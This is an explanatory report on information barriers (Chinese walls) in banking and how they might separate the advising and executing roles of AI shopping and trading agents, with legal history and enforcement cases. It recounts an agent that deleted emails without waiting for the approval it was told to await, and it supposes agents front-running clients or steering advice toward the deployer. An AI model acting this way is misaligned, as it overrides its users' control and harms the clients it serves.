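# Information Barriers Between the Advising and Executing Roles of AI Agents

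## Agents that advise and act, and the conflicts this creates

An information barrier is a set of rules and controls that keeps specified facts from people or systems that could misuse them. Banks and brokers have used such barriers, also called Chinese walls or ethical walls, for decades. They need them because a single firm often advises clients on what to buy or sell and also trades the same securities itself, so one department could profit from a plan that a client confided to another.

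AI agents have started to combine the same two jobs, advising and acting. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person as well as to answer questions, and the agent that recommends a purchase is now often the one that makes it. What the agent learns in one job can be used in the other to serve someone else's interest. One possible remedy is an information barrier, or "wall", between the two jobs. How much a wall can help depends on the kind of conflict, and at least three kinds can arise in one agent.

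### From answering to acting

A chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, explains that an agent runs on the same kind of model, but the user gives it a goal and the agent picks the steps. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasts a chatbot that helps to draft a message with an agent that receives a colleague's email, works out a likely answer and sends it. Moving from text to action removes a safeguard that chatbots have by default. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that the harm from a model's bad output is limited as long as a person has to interpret it and act on it.

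Several products of 2026 both advise users and act for them. OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that look for useful things to do without waiting for a request. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and a companion feature called Wallet lets US subscribers complete purchases inside ChatGPT (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

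Meta (2026) says its agent, Muse, draws up plans, sends email, books travel and negotiates on the user's behalf. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on an earnings call that more than 10 million people set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks, that shopping is its most common use, and that the average purchase is over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping compares, recommends and buys products. Amazon gives the example of a parent who finds a laptop for a college student but thinks it's too expensive. The parent sets a price alert, learns a few days later that the price has dropped enough, and tells Alexa to buy the laptop. A feature named Buy for Me also completes purchases from other retailers, using the customer's address and credit card.

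Each of these agents has an advising role, in which it tells a person what to do, and an executing role, in which it acts by buying, sending or trading. A single model may perform both roles under two sentences of instruction, and then the roles stay separate only if the model follows those sentences. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, but the agent deleted emails without waiting.

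### The parts of an agent

Where an information barrier could go depends on where an agent can hold information. The model consists of weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. They normally stay the same from one user to the next, and one set of weights can serve thousands of customers in both the advising and executing roles at once. The context, which is the text the model receives when it answers, changes with each answer. It usually contains the user's messages, any documents or search results the agent has fetched, and instructions from the deployer, the company that offers the agent to users.

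With stored memory, software saves notes about the user and copies them into later conversations. According to OpenAI, this lets ChatGPT start with the user's preferences, projects and constraints. Amazon's version is shared between the speaker in the kitchen and the shopping app, so a customer who discussed a science-fair volcano with the speaker can ask the app for supplies the next day. Amazon advertises that "Your conversations and preferences flow in both directions", which is convenient for the customer but the opposite of an information barrier.

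Tools are the programs an agent can call, such as a browser, a mailbox, a payment service or a broker's order-entry system. Some only read information, while others change things. Muse's users can grant the two kinds of access separately, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A tool can also use information without exposing it to the model. Muse has a small information barrier of this kind, because it logs in with passwords from secure storage that the model can't access.

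Larger systems add a coordinator, a program or model that assigns work to the parts and passes messages between them. In an example from Genasci Smith and colleagues, Uber runs subagents for writing and for data visualisation under a supervisor agent. Muse has a different kind of second agent, called Sentinel, which allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or refers it to the user. As Meta describes it, Sentinel controls what Muse may do and what may reach the internet. This is a useful check on actions, but it does not separate what Muse learns while advising from what it can use while buying.

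### A broker's assistant

Suppose a brokerage firm gives its clients an AI assistant. A client who owns 200,000 shares in a company tells the assistant of a plan to sell them all this week, and asks whether to sell all at once or in pieces. The same system places orders for the broker's other clients and trades for the broker's own profit, which is called proprietary trading. The broker now has a conflict of interest, because it could benefit itself or its other clients by serving this client badly.

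A client's sale of 200,000 shares can push the price down, and anyone who knows of it in advance can profit by selling first. Suppose the stock trades at $40.00 and every 50,000 shares sold lower the price by ten cents, with no rebound. If no one sells ahead of the client, the sale takes the price to $39.60 and brings in $7.96 million, an average of $39.80 a share.

If the executing role first sells 50,000 shares from the broker's own account at an average of $39.95, the client's sale starts at $39.90, ends at $39.50 and brings in $7.94 million. The broker then buys back its 50,000 shares at an average of $39.55 (buying lifts the price by the same ten cents) and makes $20,000, exactly what the client lost. Traders call this front-running. In this simple model, the transfer equals the price drop per share sold, times the broker's shares, times the client's shares, so it grows with the size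 of the client's plan. Real prices move less regularly, but the broker still generally gains at the client's expense. The client would lose just as much if the broker sold first for a favoured client instead of for itself.

Passing facts in the opposite direction can also do harm. Suppose the broker holds 300,000 shares of the same company and wants to sell them. An advising role with that position in its context could tell the client to wait until next week to sell, by which time the broker will have sold at the better prices. Commissions can also bias the advice. The client will soon have nearly $8 million to reinvest, and a fund that pays the broker 1 percent would earn it about $80,000, while a comparable fund might pay nothing. The client would find such bias hard to spot because the advice need not contain a false statement, and there is usually a respectable case for waiting a week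 and for either fund.

In the remaining conflict, the assistant could favour the broker without seeing the client's plan, the broker's holdings or the commission schedule. The broker, as deployer, can use the context to instruct the assistant to favour the broker's own funds. It can also train the model with a reward that rises with the broker's revenue, which builds the preference into the weights.

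| Conflict | Fact that does the harm | Role that holds it | Harm to the client | Does a barrier address it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the client's plan | The plan to sell 200,000 shares | Executing | The system sells first for the broker or for another client, and the client gets a lower price | Yes |
| Bent advice | The broker's holdings or commissions | Advising | The client sells too late, or buys a worse fund | Yes |
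| Built-in favouritism | None: an instruction or a reward is enough | Either | Advice or order handling suits the broker | No |

An information barrier meant to prevent misuse of a client's plan keeps the plan from any agent that trades for the broker or for other clients. The separation can't be total, because some agent has to place the client's own order. A barrier meant to prevent biased advice keeps information about the broker's holdings and commissions from the advising agent, but it doesn't remove built-in favouritism.

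An information barrier can sometimes block a biased instruction by withholding the facts it depends on. If the advising role cannot see which fund pays the broker most, it cannot follow an instruction to recommend that fund. But the deployer can rewrite the instruction to name the fund. The deployer also usually builds the barrier and decides what information may pass through it.

From the outside, advice skewed by information in an agent's context can look the same as favouritism its deployer built in. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. They call this the agentic loyalty problem, and stress that it involves the deployer, a party computer science has tended to leave out. The example doesn't specify how the deal affected the choice. Removing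 the deal's terms from the agent's context should help if their presence there tilted the comparison, but it changes nothing if the deployer told the agent to prefer the seller or trained it to.

Asking the user to approve the purchase would not help much in either case, because the user sees an offer below the limit and never learns of the cheaper one. People who must approve every small action may also begin to do so reflexively, as Meta's executives acknowledged, according to Axios.

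### The same conflicts in shopping

Shopping agents already on sale create these incentives. Buy for Me shows Amazon what its customers buy from competitors. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that an operator who collects competitive intelligence from the transactions its agent executes is misusing information, much like a lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets. The price at which a customer would buy that laptop is similar information. Using it to send the customer an alert is harmless, but it is also valuable to anyone who sets the price.

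Advertising gives a company a motive to bias its agent's advice. Amazon Ads tells advertisers in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) that sponsored products appear inside Alexa for Shopping conversations, "at the moment of decision", and that Alexa can then complete the transaction. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that customers do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether its recommendations put their interests ahead of Amazon's margins and advertising relationships. This does not establish that Alexa steers anyone to a worse product, but a customer would have trouble finding out if it did.

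Meta has put something close to a real information barrier between Muse and its advertising systems. It states that Muse does not share a person's conversations with those systems. Six weeks after Muse's launch, Zuckerberg said that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov observes that shopping through Muse gives Meta greater influence over which sellers people discover. The barrier is worth having because it keeps users' conversations out of the advertising business, but it does not address the conflict created by the fee. If Meta ever wanted Muse to prefer sellers who pay, it could change Muse's instructions or training without any conversation leaving the user's virtual machine.

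### Why finance is the precedent

Law firms also use information barriers, and doctors also hold secrets that other people could profit from, but finance is the closer match. Financial firms, like the broker's assistant, advise clients, execute their orders and trade for themselves, sometimes in the same security on the same day. A bank may advise a company on a secret takeover while its analysts publish opinions on the shares and its traders deal in them. Breaking up such firms would end many of these conflicts, but clients would lose any benefit of getting every service from one firm. Information barriers are a compromise that lets a firm keep offering all these services while restricting what its departments share. Deployers of AI agents face much the same choice, since an agent becomes more useful as it gains access to more of a person's data.

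Financial firms also record the time and price of each order, and regulators have spent decades investigating whether traders used information they should not have had. Nothing comparable exists yet for personal agents, so most of the evidence on how information barriers hold up under pressure comes from banks and brokers.

The comparison is weakest in how the two roles are separated. A bank's wall separates people, and an adviser who never hears of the takeover cannot act on it. In the broker's assistant, the adviser and the trader may run on the same model weights, read the same stored memory and take messages from the same coordinator, so its engineers have to create the separation that a bank gets by hiring two people.

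## How a financial information barrier works and what the law credits it with

Employing different people as adviser and trader does not by itself stop information from passing between them. At the same bank, they may share a lift, a computer network and a boss, and both may earn more when the bank does well. So most of a bank's information barrier consists of procedures, and Poser (1988), in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?*, calls the wall simply a metaphor for these procedures. The law gives a firm some credit for having them, though how much depends on the country and on who is complaining.

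### One merger secret, part by part

Suppose a manufacturer hires a bank to advise it on a merger with a smaller rival. The rival's shares trade at $30, and the manufacturer plans to pay $42 each. Anyone who buys 10,000 shares before the announcement stands to make about $120,000, and the bank's own traders trade such shares every day. The plan is material nonpublic information (MNPI), a fact not yet public that would matter to a reasonable investor.

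The bank begins with physical separation. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, describe workplaces with separate entrances and opaque, soundproof partitions. Computer systems need the same division, so the bank keeps the deal's files in folders that the traders' accounts cannot open. Poser reports an unusual measure at the headquarters that the investment bank First Boston built in the early 1980s, where the lifts did not stop at the mergers floor and visitors had to ride past it and walk down a flight of stairs.

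Physical separation does not prevent telephone calls, so the bank also limits how many people know about a deal. Under need-to-know access, advisers learn only about the deals they work on. A policy that the broker Merrill Lynch adopted in 1968 allowed its underwriters, who sell new securities for companies, to share a client's secrets with senior executives, the legal department, people working directly on the sale, research staff whose views they needed, and other firms considering a share in the sale. The policy was strict by the standards of an ordinary office, but it still allowed a secret to reach four or five departments.

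Next, the bank's compliance officers put both companies on a confidential watch list. Trading in the two shares continues as usual while the officers look for signs of a leak. A restricted list goes further by barring staff from recommending the listed securities or trading them for the firm. This protects the market even if the secret has already leaked past the barrier, but listing a company can itself give the secret away. If the bank's analysts abruptly withdraw their advice to buy the rival's shares, clients may guess why. In the 1970s the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggested avoiding this by listing a company as soon as the firm takes on work likely to involve secrets, before it learns any. The listing then reveals only that the firm has a new client, but the ban on ordinary business lasts longer.

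Halfway through the talks, the advisers want to know whether the rival's newest product will sell, and a research analyst on the other side of the wall can tell them. To consult her, they need a wall-crossing, a recorded approval that lets a person receive facts from across the wall. Compliance officers approve the request, log her name, the time and the reason, and explain what she must stop doing. Merrill's 1968 policy put anyone who received such information under the same restrictions as the underwriters. So the analyst cannot publish on either company, or discuss them with traders, until the deal is public or abandoned. Every crossing adds a possible leak and takes someone away from their normal work.

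Some people always need to see both sides of the wall. If the bank lends $2 billion towards the merger, someone must weigh that loan against everything else the bank has at stake, and compliance officers cannot watch for leaks without knowing what might leak. These people are above the wall. They may use what they know to protect the firm but not to steer its trades, and checking how they use information is harder than restricting who can see it. Poser thought that deciding how high the wall should reach was a difficult management question. Senior managers who know nothing about current deals cannot guide the firm's policy well, but a wall protects less when the same managers make decisions on both sides of it.

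Now suppose the trading desk buys 40,000 of the rival's shares four days before the announcement. Surveillance software compares the purchase with the watch list, and a compliance officer asks the trader to explain it. The explanation may well be innocent. Tuch points out in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls* that the spread of information rarely leaves a trace, that any witnesses probably took part in it, and that luck or skill can account for a well-timed trade. The bank therefore keeps the dated lists, the log of wall-crossings, the times of orders, and recordings of calls and messages. An investigator can use these records to find out whether the trader spoke to an adviser an hour before buying, so the bank doesn't have to rely almost entirely on the trader's word.

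### From a leak at Merrill Lynch to a legal duty

American firms built these walls because of insider trading. In a 1961 case, *Cady, Roberts*, a brokerage employee who sat on a company's board learned that the company was about to cut its dividend. He told a partner in the brokerage, who sold customers' shares before the news came out. The partner argued that he had a duty to use the information for the customers. The SEC rejected this argument and held that a person with inside information must disclose it or not trade. A federal appeals court adopted the same rule in 1968.

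Two older principles of agency law, the law on people who act for others, made the rule awkward for firms with many departments. An agent owes a client undivided loyalty, and the law often treats what employees learn at work as known to their employer. The law could therefore treat a firm as knowing something that nobody on its trading desk had heard. The firm could also owe one client a warning that it had promised another client not to give.

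The wall entered American securities law with the *Merrill Lynch* case of 1968. Merrill was preparing to sell bonds for Douglas Aircraft in June 1966 when Douglas told Merrill's underwriters that production problems had substantially reduced its expected earnings. The underwriters told Merrill's institutional sales staff, who told several large customers. Those customers sold their Douglas shares and also sold borrowed shares to profit from the fall, while Merrill kept buying Douglas shares for other customers who did not know about the problems. Merrill settled without admitting the SEC's allegations and agreed to adopt the need-to-know policy. Poser stresses that the SEC wanted a practical precaution and did not suggest that a wall would excuse a firm if something went wrong. The SEC also declined to predict whether Merrill's policy would work.

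Another broker, Shearson, Hammill & Co., soon used its wall as a defense. It had received bad news in confidence from a shipping client, Tidal Marine, while its salesmen were still urging customers to buy Tidal Marine's shares. A customer sued, and in *Slade v. Shearson* (1974) the firm argued that it had not been disloyal because its wall had kept the news from the salesmen. The district court refused to dismiss the suit, reasoning that Shearson had chosen to take on duties to both sides and had to accept any commercial disadvantage that resulted. An appeals court sent the case back for more facts, including whether the wall had actually kept information from passing, and the parties settled. The SEC's suggestion about restricted lists comes from its brief in this case. The SEC agreed that salesmen should not use inside information, but it also thought a firm should not recommend shares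 when it had information that contradicted the recommendation. A list that stops all recommendations of the shares meets both requirements.

The SEC first gave walls legal effect in 1980 with Rule 14e-3. The rule covers tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. It bans trading on secret knowledge of an offer, but exempts a firm if the individual who made the investment decision did not know the secret and the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent misuse. Poser lists three limits: a wall alone might not count as reasonable procedures, the exemption did not protect a firm against its own customers' claims, and the SEC maintained that a firm holding such a secret should not trade for its own account at all.

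Congress made a wall, or something like one, compulsory in 1988 with the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information (MNPI), and Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires the same of investment advisers. Lee and colleagues note that failing to maintain a strict enough wall is an offence even without evidence that anyone misused the information.

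### The bargain

Courts still disagreed on whether insider trading required proof that a trader had used material nonpublic information (MNPI) or only that the trader knowingly possessed it. In 2000, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which is close to the second view. Under the rule, a trade is "on the basis of" MNPI if the person making it was aware of the information at the time. The SEC reasoned that a trader who is aware of inside information inevitably uses it. Prosecutors must still prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or something close to it.

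If the awareness test applied to a whole bank, the bank advising the manufacturer could not trade the rival's shares for months, because it knows about the merger. Rule 10b5-1 therefore gives firms a defence. Its current text, in the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, requires a firm to show that "the individual making the investment decision" was not aware of the information. The firm must also have had reasonable policies, given the nature of its business, to ensure that such individuals would not break the law. Those policies may ban trades in the affected securities, as a restricted list does, or keep the individuals from learning the information, as a wall does.

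This is the legal bargain. The trader who bought 40,000 shares has done nothing wrong if he knew nothing, and neither has the bank if its wall was reasonable, although a team two floors up knew the price and the date. (Had the manufacturer planned a tender offer, the bank would also have to satisfy Rule 14e-3.)

European law offers a similar exchange. Under Article 9 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a court may not conclude that a firm used inside information merely because the firm possessed it. This protection applies only if the firm has adequate and effective arrangements to ensure that neither the natural person who decided on the trade nor any other natural person who may have influenced the decision had the information. The firm must also not have encouraged or induced the trade. As worded, the European test is more demanding than the American one because it also covers people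 who influence a decision and requires effective arrangements rather than reasonable ones.

Information barriers are good for firms and the market, but may benefit customers less. When the SEC adopted Rule 14e-3, it suggested that firms might need to tell customers about their barriers, since a firm with a barrier does not use everything it knows for each customer's benefit. Tuch describes the same effect as a benefit to the firm, because the barrier reconciles a duty to tell one client with a duty to keep information confidential for another.

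Britain went furthest in giving walls legal weight. Until October 1986, members of the London Stock Exchange had to choose between acting for customers and dealing for themselves. When the exchange let firms do both, new conduct rules extended the legal effect of walls well beyond insider trading. One rule, which closely fits the broker's assistant, barred a firm holding a customer's unexecuted order from trading the same security for its own account unless a wall kept the order from the people trading. In its 1985 policy paper, the government had objected to relying on walls on the grounds that they restrict "flows of information and not the conflicts of interest themselves".

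### The stricter English courts

English judges were stricter when a client's confidential information was at risk. The House of Lords decided *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* in 1998, though the case is usually cited by its 1999 law report. The accountants KPMG had spent 18 months helping Prince Jefri of Brunei with a lawsuit and had learned in detail what he owned and through which companies. Some 168 staff worked on his affairs between 1996 and 1998, for about £4.6 million. Within two months of finishing, KPMG agreed to help Brunei's investment agency trace missing money, an inquiry partly aimed at the prince.

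KPMG's wall had many of the parts a bank's would have. The firm picked staff who said they held none of the prince's secrets, gave them separate file servers and a restricted room in a separate building, and deleted the old electronic files. Its solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project and contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, but could not find another 23 who had left the firm.

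The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, stopped the work anyway. A later England and Wales High Court case, *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), quotes Lord Millett's reasoning at length. A firm's duty is to keep a former client's information confidential, "not merely to take all reasonable steps to do so". Once the client shows that the firm holds relevant secrets and is acting for an opponent, the firm must prove that there is no real risk of disclosure. The court starts by assuming that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm". KPMG could not overcome that assumption because too many people had rotated through the two projects, and it had put up its wall just for this work, inside a single department.

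CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) reports that Lord Millett contrasted this with the financial industry, where good practice requires established arrangements between separate departments. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that he expected an adequate wall to include physical separation, strict procedures and monitoring by compliance officers. These features would all be familiar to a bank.

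The High Court softened the ruling within months. Robson Rhodes, an accounting firm, had been helping investors to sue a rival firm and then agreed to merge with it. Only about four people, and perhaps a couple of secretaries, knew the investors' secrets. Mr Justice Laddie asked "will the barriers work?" and thought it did not matter when a firm had built them. He let the merger proceed on condition that the people who knew the secrets were physically separated from the people involved in the lawsuit. He dismissed the risk of a chance meeting at a Christmas party. This seems the better test, because a barrier can work or fail whatever its age, but it still requires more than reasonable effort.

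Both cases concerned former clients. Lord Millett described a stricter rule for existing clients, under which a firm cannot act for and against the same client at the same time without that client's consent, even if it has a wall. The rule is looser for stockbrokers because, according to Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind*, their contracts carry an implied term that lets them act for competing clients and keep each one's information confidential. A client of a broker's AI assistant is an existing client, so the broker's position in England would depend heavily on what the client had agreed to.

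### A wall down the middle of one head

Poser doubted that walls deserved even the limited credit American law gave them. At some firms, he wrote, the wall was "nothing but a convenient fiction" for avoiding liability. He argued that employees had to act against their own interests to respect a wall, and were unlikely to be caught if they didn't. Staff also move between departments, keep their old friends and discuss work at lunch, and a firm that policed all this would have to become a small police state. Regulators had not issued rules on what a proper wall should contain. When the SEC asked for comments in 1986 on a plan to let large brokers own firms that made markets on the New York Stock Exchange, six of the twelve industry respondents opposed it because they expected the required walls to fail.

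Poser wrote before Congress imposed the 1988 duties, and he relied on cases and interviews rather than trading data. He acknowledged that there were no empirical studies of how well walls worked. His evidence shows that walls can fail, but not how often. He also objected that even a wall that works perfectly keeps managers ignorant of the firm they are supposed to supervise, and customers ignorant of things their broker knows.

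Poser also mentions a securities practitioner who claimed to have a Chinese wall running down the middle of his head. He thought it unlikely that a psychological wall would give legal protection. A single AI model told to advise in one conversation and trade in another, and to forget each while doing the other, is in much the same position.

### When the trader is a model

When lawyers at Skadden examined the question in July 2026, no reported case had addressed insider trading by or through an AI model. In *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, Michael, Griswold and colleagues argue for asking whether people designed a system that foreseeably lets material nonpublic information influence trades or recommendations, which avoids having to decide whether a machine can commit insider trading. Scienter would then depend on the state of mind of the firm's staff, not the model's. An employee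 who sets up a trading model knowing that it can read a client's secret, or who deliberately avoids finding out, could expose the firm to liability.

The wording of the defence assumes a human trader. Suppose the executing role of the broker's assistant learns of the client's plan to sell 200,000 shares and sells 50,000 from the broker's account, with no person approving the order. Rule 10b5-1 covers a breach of duty to whoever supplied the information, so the client's plan could qualify as MNPI if it is big enough to matter to investors. The defence depends partly on what "the individual making the investment decision" knew, and it is unclear who that was. There may have been no such individual, in which case the broker could never use the defence, even if its wall had been perfect. Or it may have been the head of the trading desk, who never saw the plan. The broker would then meet the knowledge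 condition even though its model traded on the information the wall was supposed to contain. The broker would still have to show that its policies were reasonable, which would be hard if they had left the plan in the model's context.

Treating information in the model's context as something the trader was aware of would best serve the rule's purpose. The SEC's reason for choosing awareness fits a model fairly well, since everything in the context is an input to the calculation that produces the trade, even if some of it makes no difference. Information outside the context is harder to classify. A human trader is not aware of every file on the network, but a model with a search tool can find and read one in seconds. Michael and colleagues warn that when agents put material from several deals into a shared knowledge base, a model may retrieve one client's secrets while working for another.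 A cautious firm would treat the trader as aware of everything the trading model can retrieve, not only what it read.

Rule 10b5-1 mentions software in a separate defence for trades planned in advance. A person may trade while aware of a secret if, before learning it, they adopted a written plan in good faith that fixes the trades, or that sets amounts, prices and dates by a formula, "algorithm, or computer program". A conventional program that sells 1,000 shares whenever the price passes $45 fits this defence easily, but an agent that reads the news each morning and uses its judgement fits much less well, because a new document in its context can change what it does. Any change to the amount, price or timing of the trades ends the old plan and begins a new one, and most traders other than the issuing company and its directors and officers must then wait 30 days before trading. A firm that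 rewrites an agent's instructions after learning a secret would therefore risk losing this defence. It is an open question whether retraining the model has the same effect.

Article 9 of the European regulation has a different gap, because its test covers only what natural persons knew. If a coordinator passes the merger file to a trading model and no human reads it, the firm could argue that no natural person involved in the trade had the information. A court could answer that arrangements which allow this are not effective. It could also say that Article 9 only prevents the inference that a firm used information because it possessed it. A log showing the merger file in the model's context just before it bought the rival's shares would be direct evidence of use, and the firm would need to do more than show that no human read the file. Article 9 also refers to people who may have influenced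 the decision, which could include an engineer who knew the secret and configured the model.

American law may also treat a firm as knowing what its engineers know. Michael and colleagues write that courts do not automatically attribute to a firm every fact its employees know, but may attribute the knowledge of staff who act within their responsibilities. Their examples are the people who load data, develop models, approve systems, manage portfolios, trade and carry out surveillance. In a bank of the 1980s, few of these people would have seen a merger file. Someone who connects an AI system to the bank's documents may be able to see every document, and belongs above the wall for the same reason as a compliance officer.

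The 1988 duties are likely to cause firms trouble sooner than any insider-trading charge, since a regulator can enforce them without a completed trade or any theory of what information a model has. Michael and colleagues suggest separating data by deal or client, limiting which models and users can reach it, requiring approval before a model uses sensitive information, and keeping logs that compliance staff can review. They also warn that employees on one side of a wall can query a model on the other side. They consider it useful to tell a model not to trade on a secret, but say this may not be enough. Sections 15(g) and 204A require reasonable policies, and regulators judge reasonableness partly by what the rest of the industry does. The industry has no settled practice for AI systems yet, so firms cannot be sure whether their barriers are adequate.

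These securities rules do not apply outside finance, so they do not cover a parent who tells a shopping agent the most they would pay for a laptop. The duty in *Bolkiah* has a broader basis, which Lord Hope traced to principles that apply wherever a client has a confidential relationship with the person they do business with. A shopper might argue that telling an agent their price limit creates such a relationship, though the company may well deny this in its terms of service.

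## How barriers have failed: the enforcement record

No settled practice exists for AI systems, so the best guide to what a barrier must withstand is the cases in which a bank's barrier failed or nearly did. Five cases cover most of the ways this happens, but they are not equally good evidence. Four ended in settlements, in which the firm pays and accepts an order, often without admitting the facts, so no trial tested the regulator's account. The bank won the fifth case at trial.

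### A database that anyone could open

Virtu Americas, a broker, executed orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. Section 15(g) required it to have policies that kept customers' orders from its own traders, and Virtu told customers that it had information barriers. The SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to early April 2019 these barriers did not protect the database of customers' completed trades. Practically anyone at the firm, including proprietary traders, could open it with one of two generic usernames and passwords that staff shared. The database showed the customer's name and each trade's security, price, volume, and side (buy or sell).

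Completed trades can reveal what a customer will trade next, even though the customer already has its price on those trades. Katten, a law firm, points out that brokers may split an institution's large order into smaller ones and trade them over several days. A trader who sees a pension fund sell 100,000 shares on Monday and another 100,000 on Tuesday can reasonably guess that the fund will sell more on Wednesday, and sell before it does.

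Katten also notes that the complaint alleged only a risk, and the SEC did not claim that any proprietary trader had opened the database without authority or traded on its contents. Shared passwords make that hard to establish either way, because a log can record which account opened a file but not which of the account's many users did. Virtu has said, according to KELO-FM, that it reported the problem to the SEC itself in 2019, and that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database. A barrier could plausibly fail this way without anyone deciding to remove it, if someone moves the data but not the restrictions on it. Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) recounts the SEC's allegation that Virtu identified deficiencies in August 2018 and did not fix them until April 2019.

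The case ended in December 2025. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accept a permanent injunction against violating Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC agreed to drop all its other claims, including fraud claims over what Virtu had told customers, which had survived a motion to dismiss, as the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) reports. At a hearing in 2024, lawyers for both sides agreed that there were no earlier cases on point about Section 15(g). A firm that wants to know what the section requires of an AI system will have to rely mostly on the many settlements, because there are very few judgments.

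### People who were allowed to know

Morgan Stanley's failure began with staff who were entitled to know about clients' block trades. In a block trade, a bank buys a large holding of shares at a discount to the market price and resells it as quickly as it can. The seller needs secrecy for the same reason as the client of the broker's assistant. The bank's syndicate desk, which arranged these trades, was on the private side of the wall with other staff who routinely hold clients' secrets, while its ordinary share traders were on the public side. The bank's policy barred the desk from giving inside information to those traders without a wall-crossing, and from giving confidential information to outsiders who had not agreed to protect it.

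The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024) found that from at least June 2018 to August 2021 the head of the desk, Pawan Passi, and a senior colleague told favoured investors about sales in advance. On 19 March 2019, for instance, an investment company emailed the desk at 1:35 pm to invite bids for up to 43 million shares in Invitation Homes, and thanked it for keeping the discussion confidential. Passi phoned a hedge fund portfolio manager in the same minute. Between 2:10 and 4:03 the manager used swaps to bet $22.2 million that the shares would fall. They closed 1.3 per cent below their 2:10 price. At 4:18 Morgan Stanley made the winning bid of $23.22 a share for all 43 million.

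A 1.3 per cent fall in the share price costs a seller of 43 million shares about $13 million, though the order does not establish how much of the fall the fund caused. The fund then received 2.5 million shares from the block, and Morgan Stanley made about $3.4 million. The arrangement suited the bank because a fund that has bet against a stock needs shares to close its position, so Morgan Stanley could bid knowing that it already had a buyer for part of the block.

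A wall between departments could not have stopped this, because Passi's job gave him the information and he could pass it on by telephone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Morgan Stanley accepted, says that most of the calls it describes were on lines the bank did not regularly record. It also shows that the bank used its wall as a selling point. One employee told a prospective seller that Morgan Stanley was the only firm to price blocks entirely on the private side, and that rivals caused leaks by bringing traders over the wall.

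The SEC's findings contradict that pitch. The desk consulted public-side traders, who knew the market better, for help pricing blocks. It put them through a wall-crossing when the sale was registered with the SEC but typically skipped this step for unregistered sales, so the traders could hear about a possible sale and keep trading the stock. Their division sold some of the same stocks short (sold borrowed shares) while the desk was still negotiating. In its order, the SEC made no finding that the traders had traded on what the desk told them, but it found that the bank had not monitored them closely enough to know whether they had.

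Even when the bank's surveillance software raised an alert, reviewers could misread it. One alert concerned short sales on 16 and 17 February 2021, during negotiations over a block that changed hands after the market closed on the 17th. Almost a year later, a reviewer concluded that trading on inside information had been impossible because the block trade took place outside market hours. The reviewer should have checked when the bank learned of the deal, not when it took place.

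Morgan Stanley agreed to pay the SEC about $249 million and federal prosecutors about $153 million, though much of the second sum counted towards the first. The bank and Passi both admitted that the desk had promised sellers confidentiality and then broken the promise. The finding about the internal wall comes only from the SEC's settled order. Prosecutors did not charge the bank, and they deferred Passi's prosecution on condition of good behaviour. In *U.S. Attorney Announces Agreements With Morgan Stanley And Former Senior Employee*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accepted that the bank had applied its controls in good faith and reported no evidence that management knew of the leaks, which the controls missed for three years.

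### An exception that nobody defined

Goldman Sachs had a rule against selective disclosure, which required research analysts to share anything new and material they had to say about a company with all the firm's clients at once. In November 2006 the firm added an exception for comments on "short-term trading issues or market color", but defined neither term. Some analysts thought an idea with an eleven-month horizon could count as short-term, as long as their published rating covered twelve months.

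The exception mattered because Goldman had just begun to hold weekly "huddles", at which analysts gave their best short-term ideas to the firm's traders. From 2007 analysts also phoned these ideas to about 180 hedge funds and investment managers, chosen for the commissions they paid or might pay. The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2012) describes an analyst who singled out a company at a huddle in April 2008, when a report upgrading its shares had already been drafted. Goldman published the upgrade four business days later. In July 2008 another analyst told a huddle to expect pressure on a company, and downgraded it the next day. Goldman's policies did not forbid either analyst to discuss the stock.

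Between January 2007 and August 2009, Goldman's analysts changed ratings hundreds of times within five business days of a huddle that involved the stock. The SEC did not find that analysts had revealed the coming changes in these meetings, and some overlap is likely by chance when each huddle could cover 15 or 20 stocks. It faulted Goldman for having no process to identify such cases, which left the firm unable to tell whether a case was a coincidence or a leak.

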